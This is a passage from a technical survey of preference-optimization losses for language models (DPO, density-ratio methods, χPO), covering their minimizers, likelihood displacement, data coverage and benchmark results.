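If we take $h$ to be half the logistic $h$ from the table, this simplifies to $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which is the DPO loss. KLIEP gives $e^{-m} - m$, and least squares gives $e^{-2m} - 2e^{m}$ up to a constant.

Kim and colleagues prove that every such loss has the same minimizer as DPO, provided the model is flexible enough and the data reach every pair. The gradients show why. For any $h$, a training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The choice of $h$ affects only the size of the step, which is proportional to a weight that *BSO* writes as

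$$W_h(R) = R^2\,h''(R) + \tfrac{1}{R}\,h''(1/R)$$

This formula implies that $W_h(1/R) = W_h(R)/R$ for every $h$. When the margin of C over A is 2, for instance, a pair with A chosen over C has $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the weight of a pair with C chosen over A. In the earlier example, C is also chosen over A 7.4 times as often as A is chosen over C, so the two groups of pairs cancel exactly at a margin of 2 under any of these loss functions.

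Although the balance point is the same, the weights themselves differ greatly. Here are the weights for DPO and for least squares, with the latter divided by 8 so that both start at one half:

| Margin of the pair | −5 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| Least squares, scaled | 5,507 | 13.7 | 0.50 | 1.85 | 37.1 |

If a pair with C chosen over A has a margin of 2, the model fits it well. DPO then reduces the pair's weight to less than a quarter of its initial value, while least squares raises it to almost four times its initial value. If the model gets the pair badly wrong, with a margin of −2, the weight rises to 0.88 under DPO and 13.7 under least squares. DPO's weight cannot exceed 1, which limits the damage from a mislabelled pair. Under least squares, one mislabelled pair at a margin of −5 has as much weight as about 3,000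 pairs at a margin of 2.

Real data, however, almost never contain the same pair in both orders. Kim and colleagues prove that the weight is always positive, so each step on an observed pair, taken alone, pushes its margin up. Without the reversed pair, nothing cancels this push at the right margin. Under DPO the push weakens as the margin grows, while under least squares it eventually gets stronger. In practice, limited training and the parameters shared across all pairs limit the margins.

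Kim and colleagues prefer a family they call scaled Basu's power divergence (SBA), whose weight is $(R^{\lambda+1}+R^{-\lambda})/4$. SBA becomes a scaled KLIEP at $\lambda = 0$ and the scaled least squares in the table at $\lambda = 1$, and its weights resemble DPO's at $\lambda = -0.5$. In their tests, win rates and diversity both improved as $\lambda$ rose, up to a point. Larger values of $\lambda$ also spread the margins more widely, and Kim and colleagues think this may explain the improvement.

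They compared the losses on a dialogue task with Pythia, an open model of 2.8 billion parameters, and GPT-4 as the judge:

| Method | Win rate against preferred responses | Entropy of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 33.5% | 3.51 |
| DPO | 48.5% | 2.80 |
| KLIEP | 48.5% | 2.90 |
| Least squares | 50.5% | 2.91 |
| SBA | 57.0% | 3.01 |

Higher entropy means more varied outputs. All the win rates are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 comparisons for each and a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. If so, only SBA's lead over DPO is large enough to take seriously. That lead was larger on a summarization task with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, 61% to 47%.

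Changing the KL penalty, unlike changing $h$, changes the optimal policy. Kim and colleagues also tested methods that replace this penalty, including one with the chi-squared penalty used in chi-squared preference optimization. That method won 53.5% of its comparisons, but its entropy fell to 2.37.

The best-known result for BPO is a 55.9% length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo is both the opponent and the judge, and the score is adjusted for the judge's bias toward long answers. Kim and colleagues got it with Llama-3-8B-Instruct by applying their loss to SimPO, a preference method. SimPO alone scored 53.7% and DPO 48.2%, so the new loss added 2.2 points. Because SimPO uses no reference model, the result is weak evidence about log ratios to a reference. A more relevant test replaced DPO's logistic loss on Mistral-7B, which raised the length-controlled win rate from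 15.1% to 19.1%.

These losses all have the same minimizer but perform differently. Kim and colleagues attribute this to limited model capacity and imperfect optimization, which keep training from reaching that minimizer. If they are right, the choice of loss determines which errors remain when training stops.

### Fitting the density of chosen responses

The next group of methods scores each response separately. An example is noise contrastive alignment (NCA), the method from Chen, He and colleagues that classifies one response at a time. On a preference pair its loss is

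$$-\log\sigma(\hat r_w) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-\hat r_w) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-\hat r_l)$$

where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. The chosen response counts once as data and half as noise. These two terms balance at $\hat r_w = \log 2$, so even a response that judges always choose has a finite target, which DPO doesn't provide.

Chen, He and colleagues prove that the method recovers the optimal policy when the rewards are known. With ordinary preference pairs, the result is different. The first term of the loss averages over the chosen responses, and the other two together average over an equal mixture of chosen and rejected responses, which is the distribution $\mu$ that the pairs were sampled from. If the reference model generated the pairs and $\beta = 1$, the minimizer is $p^+$, the density of chosen responses.

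"Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards" reports that the probability of chosen responses rose under NCA and fell under DPO. It also compares the two methods on two Mistral models trained on pairs about reasoning problems. Averaged over eight benchmarks in reasoning, coding and mathematics, the larger model scored 56.3 before preference training, 50.1 after DPO and 57.9 after NCA. The smaller model scored 24.5, 25.5 and 35.7. The paper hypothesizes that making the chosen response to a math problem less likely does harm because that response is often the correct solution. It suggests that DPO may be more suitable for general instruction-following, where the chosen response is merely the better of two.

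Xiao and colleagues fit $p^+/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with direct imitation learning (DIL), whose main version uses least squares. The loss is $-\rho_w + \tfrac12\rho_l^2$, where $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ are the policy's ratios to the reference model on the chosen and rejected responses. In the original estimator, the squared term keeps the ratio from growing too large. DIL uses rejected responses in place of reference samples, so the squared term applies only to them. For a single pair, the loss therefore keeps falling as the chosen response becomes more likely.

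DIL also did better than DPO on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Llama-3-8B scored 46.3% before preference training, 38.7% after DPO and 49.0% after DIL. Xiao and colleagues attribute DIL's advantage partly to a smaller fall in the probability of chosen responses. They also tried the logistic and KLIEP-type losses, and no loss was best on every benchmark. SLiC, a pairwise method with a hinge loss, reached 48.8% on GSM8K, so the gain over DPO does not require fitting $p^+$.

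### Consistency without Bradley-Terry

An estimator is consistent if it converges to the right answer as the data grow. DPO is consistent when the Bradley-Terry model holds and the policy is flexible enough. Higuchi and Suzuki (2025) argue that human preferences may not follow that model. In *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, they propose a method (DDRO) whose consistency does not depend on the Bradley-Terry model.

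A Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a cycle of preferences, whatever rewards it assigns. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with the same probability, say 70%. To match these probabilities, the reward differences A − B, B − C and C − A would have to be equal. They also sum to zero, so each would be zero, and the model would predict 50% for every comparison.

DDRO avoids this problem by ignoring which response beat which. It needs only a set of preferred responses and a set of unpreferred ones. It is consistent for $p^+$, but in the cycle, reaching $p^+$ can leave the reference model unchanged. If the reference model gives A, B and C equal probability, each wins exactly half of its comparisons. The chosen responses then have the same distribution as the reference model's output, so DDRO's target is the reference model itself. DPO would fit three equal rewards and arrive at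 the same policy.

The guarantee also covers any biases the annotators have. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (Takahashi et al.) uses "true human preference" to mean the distribution of preferred data as an annotator defines it. If the annotators favor long answers, a consistent estimate of $p^+$ will assign more probability to long answers.

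Consistency also depends on the fixed mixture described earlier, $\alpha p^+ + (1-\alpha)p^-$. Since $\alpha$ is the same for every prompt, judges must approve the same share of the reference model's responses to hard questions as to easy ones. The mixture must also match the reference model, but Higuchi and Suzuki trained on versions of UltraFeedback, whose responses come from various other models. If the mixture doesn't match, the fit converges to a policy other than $p^+$.

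### Why the ratio diverges, and how to cap it

When the reference model writes both responses in each pair, the ratio that DDRO fits, $p^-/p^+$, equals $(1-w)/w$, where $w$ is a response's average win rate. A response that wins one comparison in a thousand has a ratio of 999, and one that never wins has an infinite ratio. Takahashi and colleagues blame this divergence for the sudden jumps in gradient size that Higuchi and Suzuki saw in training.

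Let $\rho$ again be the policy's ratio to the reference model. In the logistic version of DDRO with $\alpha = \tfrac12$, the loss on a rejected response is $\log\big(2/(2-\rho)\big)$, and its gradient with respect to the log-probability is $\rho/(2-\rho)$. The gradient is 1 at the start of training, 19 when $\rho$ reaches 1.9 and 199 when it reaches 1.99. The loss is undefined once $\rho$ reaches 2. This can easily happen in a long response, where small increases in the probabilities of many tokens can double the probability of the whole response.

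Higuchi and Suzuki smooth the loss by applying another function to each of its terms. This removed the jumps, but as Takahashi and colleagues point out, the consistency proof doesn't cover the smoothed loss. DDRO's benchmark results, which use the smoothed loss, are still respectable. On the paired version of UltraFeedback, DDRO had higher AlpacaEval win rates than DPO for all four models tested (59.7% against 55.6% for LLaMA 7B, for example), and the two methods were close on most other benchmarks.

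Takahashi and colleagues instead fit the relative density ratio, which puts the mixture in the denominator:

$$\frac{p^+}{\alpha p^+ + (1-\alpha)p^-} \le \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

The bound holds because the denominator is never smaller than $\alpha p^+$. The ratio is $1/\alpha$ for a response that is always preferred and zero for one that never is. If $\alpha = \tfrac12$ and the reference model generates the pairs, the ratio is twice the response's win rate.

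By assumption the mixture is the reference model, so the policy's own ratio to the reference can serve as the estimate. Writing $T$ for the log of that ratio, the loss of relative density ratio optimization (RDRO) is the sum of two averages:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{preferred}}\big[(1+\alpha)\log(1+e^{T}) - T\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{unpreferred}}\big[(1-\alpha)\log(1+e^{T})\big]$$

On a preferred response, the gradient with respect to the log-probability is $(1+\alpha)\sigma(T)-1$, which lies between −1 and $\alpha$. Training raises the response's probability until its ratio reaches $1/\alpha$ and would lower it above that. On an unpreferred response, the gradient lies between 0 and $1-\alpha$. Because these gradients are bounded, no single response can dominate a step by having a very large ratio, so RDRO needs no separate smoothing. It also omits the KL penalty because a larger $\alpha$ keeps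 the policy closer to the reference model.

With $\alpha = \tfrac12$, this is exactly the NCA loss on preference pairs with $\beta = 1$, which Chen, He and colleagues had derived in a different way two years earlier.

RDRO also has a better error bound. For both methods, the bound on the expected squared difference between the policy's probabilities and $p^+$ is a constant times the sum of a misspecification term and terms that usually shrink as one over the square root of the sample size. The leading constants are

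$$\text{DDRO: } \frac{2(1-\alpha)^2}{\alpha^2 m_+^2\, c} \qquad\qquad \text{RDRO: } \frac{2}{\alpha\, c}$$

Here $c$ is a lower bound on the curvature of $h$, and $m_+$ is the smallest probability of any response that can appear as preferred. If every 100-token text can appear as preferred, $m_+$ is at most about $10^{-470}$, so DDRO's constant is at least about $10^{940}$ and the bound is useless at any realistic sample size. RDRO's constant doesn't contain $m_+$.

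Even so, RDRO's bound guarantees little for long texts. It concerns squared differences between probabilities, and almost any long response has a tiny probability under every model involved, so the squared difference is tiny even for a model with no preference training. A policy could satisfy the bound and still have density ratios that are wrong by a factor of a thousand.

Takahashi and colleagues tested RDRO on four Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, using length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates. In the first dataset, each prompt had either a preferred or an unpreferred response but not both. RDRO scored higher than DDRO on every model there, with 17.3% against 15.7% on the 8-billion-parameter Llama. In the second, every prompt had one of each, and the two methods were about level. DPO could use the second dataset as pairs:

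| Model | DDRO | RDRO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 5.2% | 5.3% | 7.1% |
| Qwen 3B | 8.5% | 8.8% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3B | 12.5% | 12.7% | 10.1% |
| Llama 8B | 17.3% | 17.1% | 16.0% |

DPO did better on both Qwen models and worse on both Llama models. If violations of the Bradley-Terry model were DPO's main weakness, methods that don't assume that model should have outperformed DPO more consistently. The comparison isn't a clean test, because DPO also had the advantage of using information about which responses were paired.

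### Whether a new loss can prevent reward hacking

Suppose long and short answers are equally good and each make up half of the reference model's output, but the judge prefers the long answer in 60% of comparisons between a long and a short one. At $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent $1/\beta$ amplifies this small preference so much that the optimal DPO policy gives long answers 98% of the time. Every other BPO loss has the same optimum, though the choice of $h$ may change how quickly the policy drifts toward long answers.

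Methods that aim at $p^+$ would stop much sooner. Among the chosen responses, 55% are long, so a perfectly trained DDRO or RDRO model would write long answers 55% of the time. A small bias in the judge therefore stays small in the policy, but real improvements are limited too. If long answers won 60% of the time because they really were better, the policy would still write them only 55% of the time. Raising $\beta$ in DPO involves a similar trade-off, and at $\beta = 1$ its optimal policy would write long answers 60% of the time.

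None of these losses can distinguish the two cases, because the comparisons are identical in both. Token-level methods have the same limitation. TDPO, which Kim and colleagues cite, applies the preference loss to individual tokens to assign reward more finely within a response, but it still learns from people's preferences between whole responses.

Telling them apart requires information from outside the comparisons. The safety method in *BSO*, for example, uses a label marking each response as safe or unsafe, and subtracts a constant $C$ from the reward of unsafe ones. This multiplies the ratio for a pair by $e^{C}$ when only the rejected response is unsafe. With the logistic $h$, this gives the loss of an earlier method, SafeDPO. A large $C$ makes training unstable, so *BSO* first swaps the preferred and rejected responses in any pair where an unsafe response beat a safe one, drops pairs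 where both are unsafe, and then trains with a moderate $C$.

The penalty changes the optimal policy, which the choice of $h$ alone can't do. Developers could penalize length in the same way, but they would need to know how much of the judges' preference for long answers is bias.

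## Responses missing from the preference data

No estimator can learn a density ratio in a region where it has no samples. In most uses of ratio estimation, people can avoid relying on the estimate in those regions. They can't do this with a language model, because its probabilities must sum to 1 over all responses. Any probability the compared responses lose goes to responses that nobody compared.

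Take the earlier example, in which the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and suppose the pairs only ever compare A with B. With unlimited data and $\beta = 1$, DPO learns that B's log ratio should exceed A's by 1, so the policy should produce B 1.63 times as often as A. Every policy in this table does so, and they all have the same loss:

| Probability of C | Probability of A | Probability of B | Average reward if C is worth 2 | Average reward if C is worth −2 |
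|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 1.35 | −0.77 |
| 0.99 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 1.99 | −1.97 |

The preference pairs contain complete information about A and B, but they don't determine whether the policy should give C almost always or never.

### Many policies with one loss

Rafailov and colleagues describe the problem with linear algebra in their 2024 paper on overoptimization. They treat the policy's log ratios as a vector with one entry for every combination of prompt and response. Each preference pair becomes a query vector, which is +1 at the chosen response, −1 at the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. The inner product of a query vector with the log-ratio vector, times $\beta$, is the margin in the DPO loss. The query vectors form the rows of a matrix $Q$, and the loss depends on the policy only through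 $Q$ times the log-ratio vector.

Their main experiments used 92,000 pairs, while a single prompt has about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. $Q$ therefore has far more columns than rows and a huge null space, which is the set of changes to the log ratios that $Q$ maps to zero. These changes do not affect the loss.

Their Proposition 1 shows that the loss has infinitely many minima that give probability to absent responses if the null space includes a change that affects only responses in the data, and every prompt has at least one response that the data lack. We can construct such a minimum from any other by using a change in the null space to lower the probabilities of some responses in the data, then raising the probability of an absent response until the probabilities sum to 1 again. Raising it doesn't change the loss, because absent responses have a zero in every row of $Q$.

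Every set of preference pairs satisfies the null-space condition. Each row of $Q$ has one +1 and one −1, so lowering the implicit rewards of all the compared responses to a prompt by the same amount never changes a margin. Rafailov and colleagues consider this condition the harder one to satisfy and give conflicting preferences as a way to meet it, but what conflicting preferences provide is a finite minimum. If one response always wins, the logistic loss keeps falling as the margin grows and has no minimum.

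Their example has three responses. In the data, $y_1$ beats $y_2$ once and $y_2$ beats $y_1$ once, so the loss is lowest when the two have equal log ratios. If the reference model gives them equal probability, the policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) minimizes the loss. So does (0.001, 0.001, 0.998), which produces $y_3$ almost every time although the data contain no evidence that $y_3$ is good. At (0, 0, 1), the loss is undefined because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

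An explicit reward model also has to extrapolate when it scores responses missing from the preference data. In the classic pipeline, however, a reinforcement learning stage follows, with a KL penalty computed on the policy's own samples. DPO has no such stage, so the policy keeps whatever probabilities the fit happens to give the missing responses.

This algebra treats the policy as a table with a free entry for each response. A real network shares its parameters across all responses, so the starting point, the architecture and the optimizer determine which of the many equal-loss policies it learns. To find out what kind of policy training reaches, Rafailov and colleagues built a miniature language, a tree with three possible actions at each of three steps, which allows 27 sequences. They first trained a small recurrent network to imitate three of the sequences. Then they trained it on a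 single preference pair made from two of those three, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with $\beta$ at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

When trained on a single preference pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability to a few sequences outside the data. Under IPO and SLiC, the two sequences in the pair could lose much of their probability. DPO's results were noisy across repeated runs, though in one run the chosen sequence kept a large share. Rafailov and colleagues chose this extreme case on purpose. It shows that ordinary gradient training can produce such policies, but not how often this happens with a large dataset.

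### Chosen responses that lose probability

In language models, the first visible sign is that the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls during training, even as the loss goes down. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Researchers had earlier attributed it to limited model capacity, to interference between many training examples or between the tokens of long responses, or to the supervised training that usually comes before DPO.

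To see whether such complications were necessary, Razin and colleagues trained on one prompt with one-token answers. Each prompt was a statement, and the model had to reply whether it agreed. After a round of supervised training on the preferred answers, they ran DPO on a single random prompt, and repeated this ten times with different prompts. The table gives the average probability of the chosen token before DPO and after its largest fall:

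| Model | Preference | Chosen token | Tokens that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | A variant of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
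| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The drops in probability range from 0.21 to 0.96. Some are harmless because the probability moved to variants that differ only in a capital letter or a leading space. But when the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings, probability also moved to tokens with the opposite meaning. Training OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to answer "Yes". The same happened without the supervised stage, and with IPO instead of DPO.

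A language model turns the text so far into a vector and scores each token by the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector. A DPO step moves the text's vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If those two token vectors are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remainder can point toward a different token.

In a one-dimensional example, the tokens lie on a scale of agreement, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the text's vector up the scale, because "No" minus "Never" is +1. If the vector moves by 1, the score of "Yes" rises by 1, that of "No" falls by 1 and that of "Never" falls by 2. The margin of "No" over "Never" grows by 1, which lowers the loss, but "Yes" also gains 2 on "No".

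For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the same idea. They sum the network's hidden vectors over each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the chosen response's sum. They then ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by this score and trained on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance, an earlier suggestion for finding harmful pairs, did not predict the drops.

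Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, give a condition that applies to any loss on pairs. Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the network's parameters. If the loss pushes the chosen response up with weight $d_w$ and the rejected one down with weight $d_l$, the chosen log-probability changes at the rate

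$$d_w \|s_w\|^2 - d_l \langle s_w, s_l \rangle$$

The inner product of the two gradients is usually positive, so lowering the rejected response's probability also tends to lower the chosen one's. Suppose the gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.8 and the rejected response's gradient is 1.5 times as long as the chosen one's. DPO gives both gradients the same weight, so the chosen response's log-probability changes at a rate proportional to 1 − 0.8 × 1.5 = −0.2, and the response loses probability. For the chosen response to avoid losing probability without the rejected one gaining any, the ratio of their weights, $d_w/d_l$, would have to be between 1.2 and 1.875.

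Losses that score each response separately can get into this range. For example, in the logistic version of Xiao and colleagues' direct imitation learning, the weight on a rejected response shrinks as the response becomes less likely. Chen, Wu and colleagues also count Kim and colleagues' BPO among the density-ratio methods that often avoid the joint decline. This is surprising because the BPO loss depends only on the margin, so its weights are equal, as in DPO.

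Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had the chat models Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two responses per unsafe prompt, and labelled refusals as better than compliance. The models already refused often, so in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. DPO then lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores prevented the drop. It also raised refusal rates more than adding a supervised loss on the chosen responses did.

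The models generated both responses themselves, as the original DPO paper recommends. This did not prevent the problem, because two samples per prompt leave nearly every possible response out of the data.

### When a falling probability is harmless

Rafailov and colleagues point out that chosen responses must lose some probability on average during training. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on these responses first, so the responses resemble its samples and their average log ratio is roughly $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. This is zero at the start of training and negative once the policy differs from the reference model. In the group's summarization experiments, win rates first rose as the chosen responses became less likely, and fell only past a certain point.

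This holds in the three-response example even with complete data and perfect training. The optimal policy's log ratio averages −0.33 under the reference distribution. If the reference model writes both responses in each pair and a judge picks the winner, the log probability of the chosen responses falls by an average of 0.08 nats at $\beta = 1$ and 0.71 nats at $\beta = 0.5$. A is the most common chosen response, and a good policy should produce it less often than the reference model does.

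So the fall in probability alone is a poor warning sign, and where the probability goes matters more. In the three-response example, it goes to C, which the pairs show to be better. In Razin and colleagues' OLMo experiment, some of it went to "Yes", which was not in the pair. They accept that displacement may often be benign in general instruction-following, where DPO has worked well.

In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found displacement, the fall in the probability of chosen responses, on held-out pairs as well as training pairs. They reduced it by multiplying the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor below 1. This made chosen responses more likely, but the model then ordered slightly fewer pairs correctly. It could still score higher than ordinary DPO on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark.

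Lowering the probability of rejected responses may even be useful. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*) separated the part of the DPO gradient that does this from the rest. Late in training, that part moved models toward the answers they would give at the end of training to prompts from a different dataset. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may help DPO generalize, but they measured which answers it favors, not how good those answers are.

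### Fixing the level of unseen responses

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, locate the freedom in one part of the DPO loss. Since $\log\sigma(z) - \log\sigma(-z) = z$, the loss over all possible pairs splits, up to a constant, into two terms:

$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[s(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] + \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\mu}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{B}(\tfrac12)\,\big\|\,\mathcal{B}(\sigma(\hat r_\theta(y_1)-\hat r_\theta(y_2)))\big)\Big]$$

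Here $\mu$ is the distribution the responses come from, $s(y)$ is a response's average win rate minus one half, and $\mathcal{B}(p)$ is a coin flip that lands heads with probability $p$. In the three-response example, $s$ is −0.15 for A, 0.07 for B and 0.26 for C. The term with $s$ acts on each response separately, raising those that win more than half the time and lowering the others. The KL term is a regularizer that doesn't involve the labels. It is smallest when all implicit rewards are equal, which makes the policy identical to the reference model.

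Ordinary DPO computes both terms on the pairs in the dataset, so the regularizer limits only the differences within those pairs. Because the regularizer needs no labels, developers could in principle apply it to every possible response. Guo and colleagues prove that if an optimal policy then exists, it gives all unseen responses the same ratio to the reference model. Responses with a positive score get a higher ratio, and those with a negative score get a lower one. The policies in the table at the start of this section would no longer tie.

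Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so PRO, the method of Guo and colleagues, groups all the unseen ones into a single "hyper response". Its probability is 1 minus the total for the labelled responses, which takes almost no computation. But this is a coarse substitute. Long texts have such small probabilities that the hyper response holds nearly all of the probability under both the trained and reference models, and its log ratio is close to zero. This fixes the level of the labelled responses' log ratios, but a bad response inside the group can still gain probability while the others lose it. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the hyper response doesn't distinguish between its members, but they consider this minor because nearly all of them start with a very low probability.

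In their experiments, the regularizer mattered most when data were scarce. They removed 99% of the desired responses from a dialogue dataset, then used PRO to train a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on single responses labelled as desired or undesired. With a regularizer weight of 2.5, the model won 5.6% of its comparisons and produced repetitive, meaningless text. With a weight of 17.5, it won 57.2%, more than the 53.4% it won with the full dataset. Raising $\beta$ by a factor of ten or a hundred did not solve the problem.

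### Measuring coverage

So far a response has been either in the data or not. Work on offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed dataset, uses a graded measure of how well the data represent what a policy would do. If the reference model writes the responses in the pairs, the coverage coefficient of a policy $\pi$ is

$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right] = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right)^{2}\right]$$

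The last form is the second moment of the density ratio under the reference model. The ratio's mean there is 1, so its variance is $C^\pi - 1$. That variance is the usual chi-squared divergence between the two distributions, and the coefficient is therefore 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. (Huang and colleagues define the divergence with an extra factor of one half, and write 1 plus twice the divergence.)

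In the three-response example, the coefficient is 1 for the reference model, 1.75 for the optimal policy, and 1/0.2 = 5 for a policy that always answers C. If a learned reward has a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$ on responses from the reference model, then by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality its average absolute error on responses from $\pi$ is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, its average absolute error on the optimal policy's responses is at most about 0.13.

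The KL divergence gives no such protection. Suppose a policy puts 1% of its probability on a response to which the reference model gives $e^{-20}$, or about 1 in 485 million. The response adds $0.01 \times (\log 0.01 + 20)$, or about 0.15 nats, to the KL divergence, which is small compared with the 3 to 12 nats of the RLHF runs described earlier. But it adds $0.01^2 \times e^{20}$, or about 48,500, to the coverage coefficient, which raises the limit on the average reward error from a tenth of a point to 22 points.

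A modest error in the reward is enough to produce such a policy. The response's log ratio is 15.4, so at $\beta = 0.1$ its implicit reward is only 1.54. If the response should be no more likely than it was under the reference policy, overestimating its reward by 1.54 makes it 4.9 million times as likely as it should be.

Theorists distinguish two kinds of guarantee about how many preference pairs are needed to match a good policy. Under single-policy coverage, the number depends on that policy's coverage coefficient. Under all-policy coverage, it depends on the largest coefficient of any policy the model could represent, including terrible ones. A policy that always gives the same response $y$ has a coefficient of $1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$. At least one of the $10^{470}$ possible 100-token texts has a reference probability of $10^{-470}$ or less, so the largest coefficient could be $10^{470}$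 or more.

DPO is guaranteed to find a good policy only if the preference data cover all policies. Huang and colleagues cite Song and colleagues (2024), among others, for this result. Even when the data cover the good policy well, DPO may choose a bad policy that the pairs don't rule out.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues therefore add a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. They follow the same steps as in the derivation of DPO. With $\rho = \pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the optimal policy now satisfies

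$$r(x,y) = \beta\,(\rho + \log\rho) + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) is DPO with $\log\rho$ replaced by $\rho + \log\rho$ and the margin clipped to a fixed range. The logarithm is still needed because a chi-squared penalty alone can set some probabilities to exactly zero, where this formula for the reward does not hold.

For ratios below 1, the logarithm dominates and χPO behaves much like DPO. For large ratios, the linear term dominates. The response with a ratio of 4.9 million had an implicit reward of 1.54 under DPO at $\beta = 0.1$. Under χPO its implicit reward is about 485,000, so no ordinary error in the reward could raise its probability that much. If rewards span a range of $R$, the optimal χPO policy never raises a response's probability by more than a factor of $1 + R/\beta$. Under the KL penalty alone, the factor can approach $e^{R/\beta}$.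 With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, these limits are 11 and about 22,000.

An example from Huang and colleagues shows the effect on a policy. There are four possible responses, two of them rare, and the model knows that one of the rare ones is excellent and the other worthless, but not which is which. In a sample of ten pairs, there is a 12% chance that neither rare response appears. Both possibilities then fit the data equally well, and training may settle on the wrong one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the two methods then give these policies:

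| Response | Reference | True reward | Learned reward | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, decent | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Rare, excellent | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | <0.001 | 0.002 |
| Rare, worthless | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Common, worthless | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | <0.001 | 0.02 |
| Average true reward | 0.30 | | | 0.03 | 0.36 |

Both methods learned the same wrong reward. DPO puts almost all its probability on what that reward favors and ends up far worse than the reference model, while χPO ends up slightly better. The decent response appears in the preference pairs, yet DPO cuts its probability from 0.50 to 0.06, so this is also a case of likelihood displacement. A larger $\beta$ would restrain DPO here, but Huang and colleagues prove that no value of $\beta$ works well in a more elaborate version of the example.

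Their main theorem gives χPO a single-policy guarantee. With a suitable $\beta$, its average true reward falls short of that of any chosen comparison policy $\pi^*$ by at most a constant times

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs, $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the model can represent, $\delta$ the chance that the guarantee fails, and $V$ a bound on differences in implicit reward. Matching a policy with four times the coverage coefficient takes four times as many pairs. The theorem assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds, that the reference model wrote the pairs, and that the policy class contains the ideal policy, which real models may not satisfy. The factor $e^{2R}$ is about 22,000 for a reward range of 5, so the theorem is more useful for showing what the error depends on than for predicting its size. Setting $\beta$ optimally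 also requires knowing $C^{\pi^*}$. Without that knowledge, the coefficient enters the bound squared.

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summaries of Reddit posts, with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4o as the judge:

| $\beta$ | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
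| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

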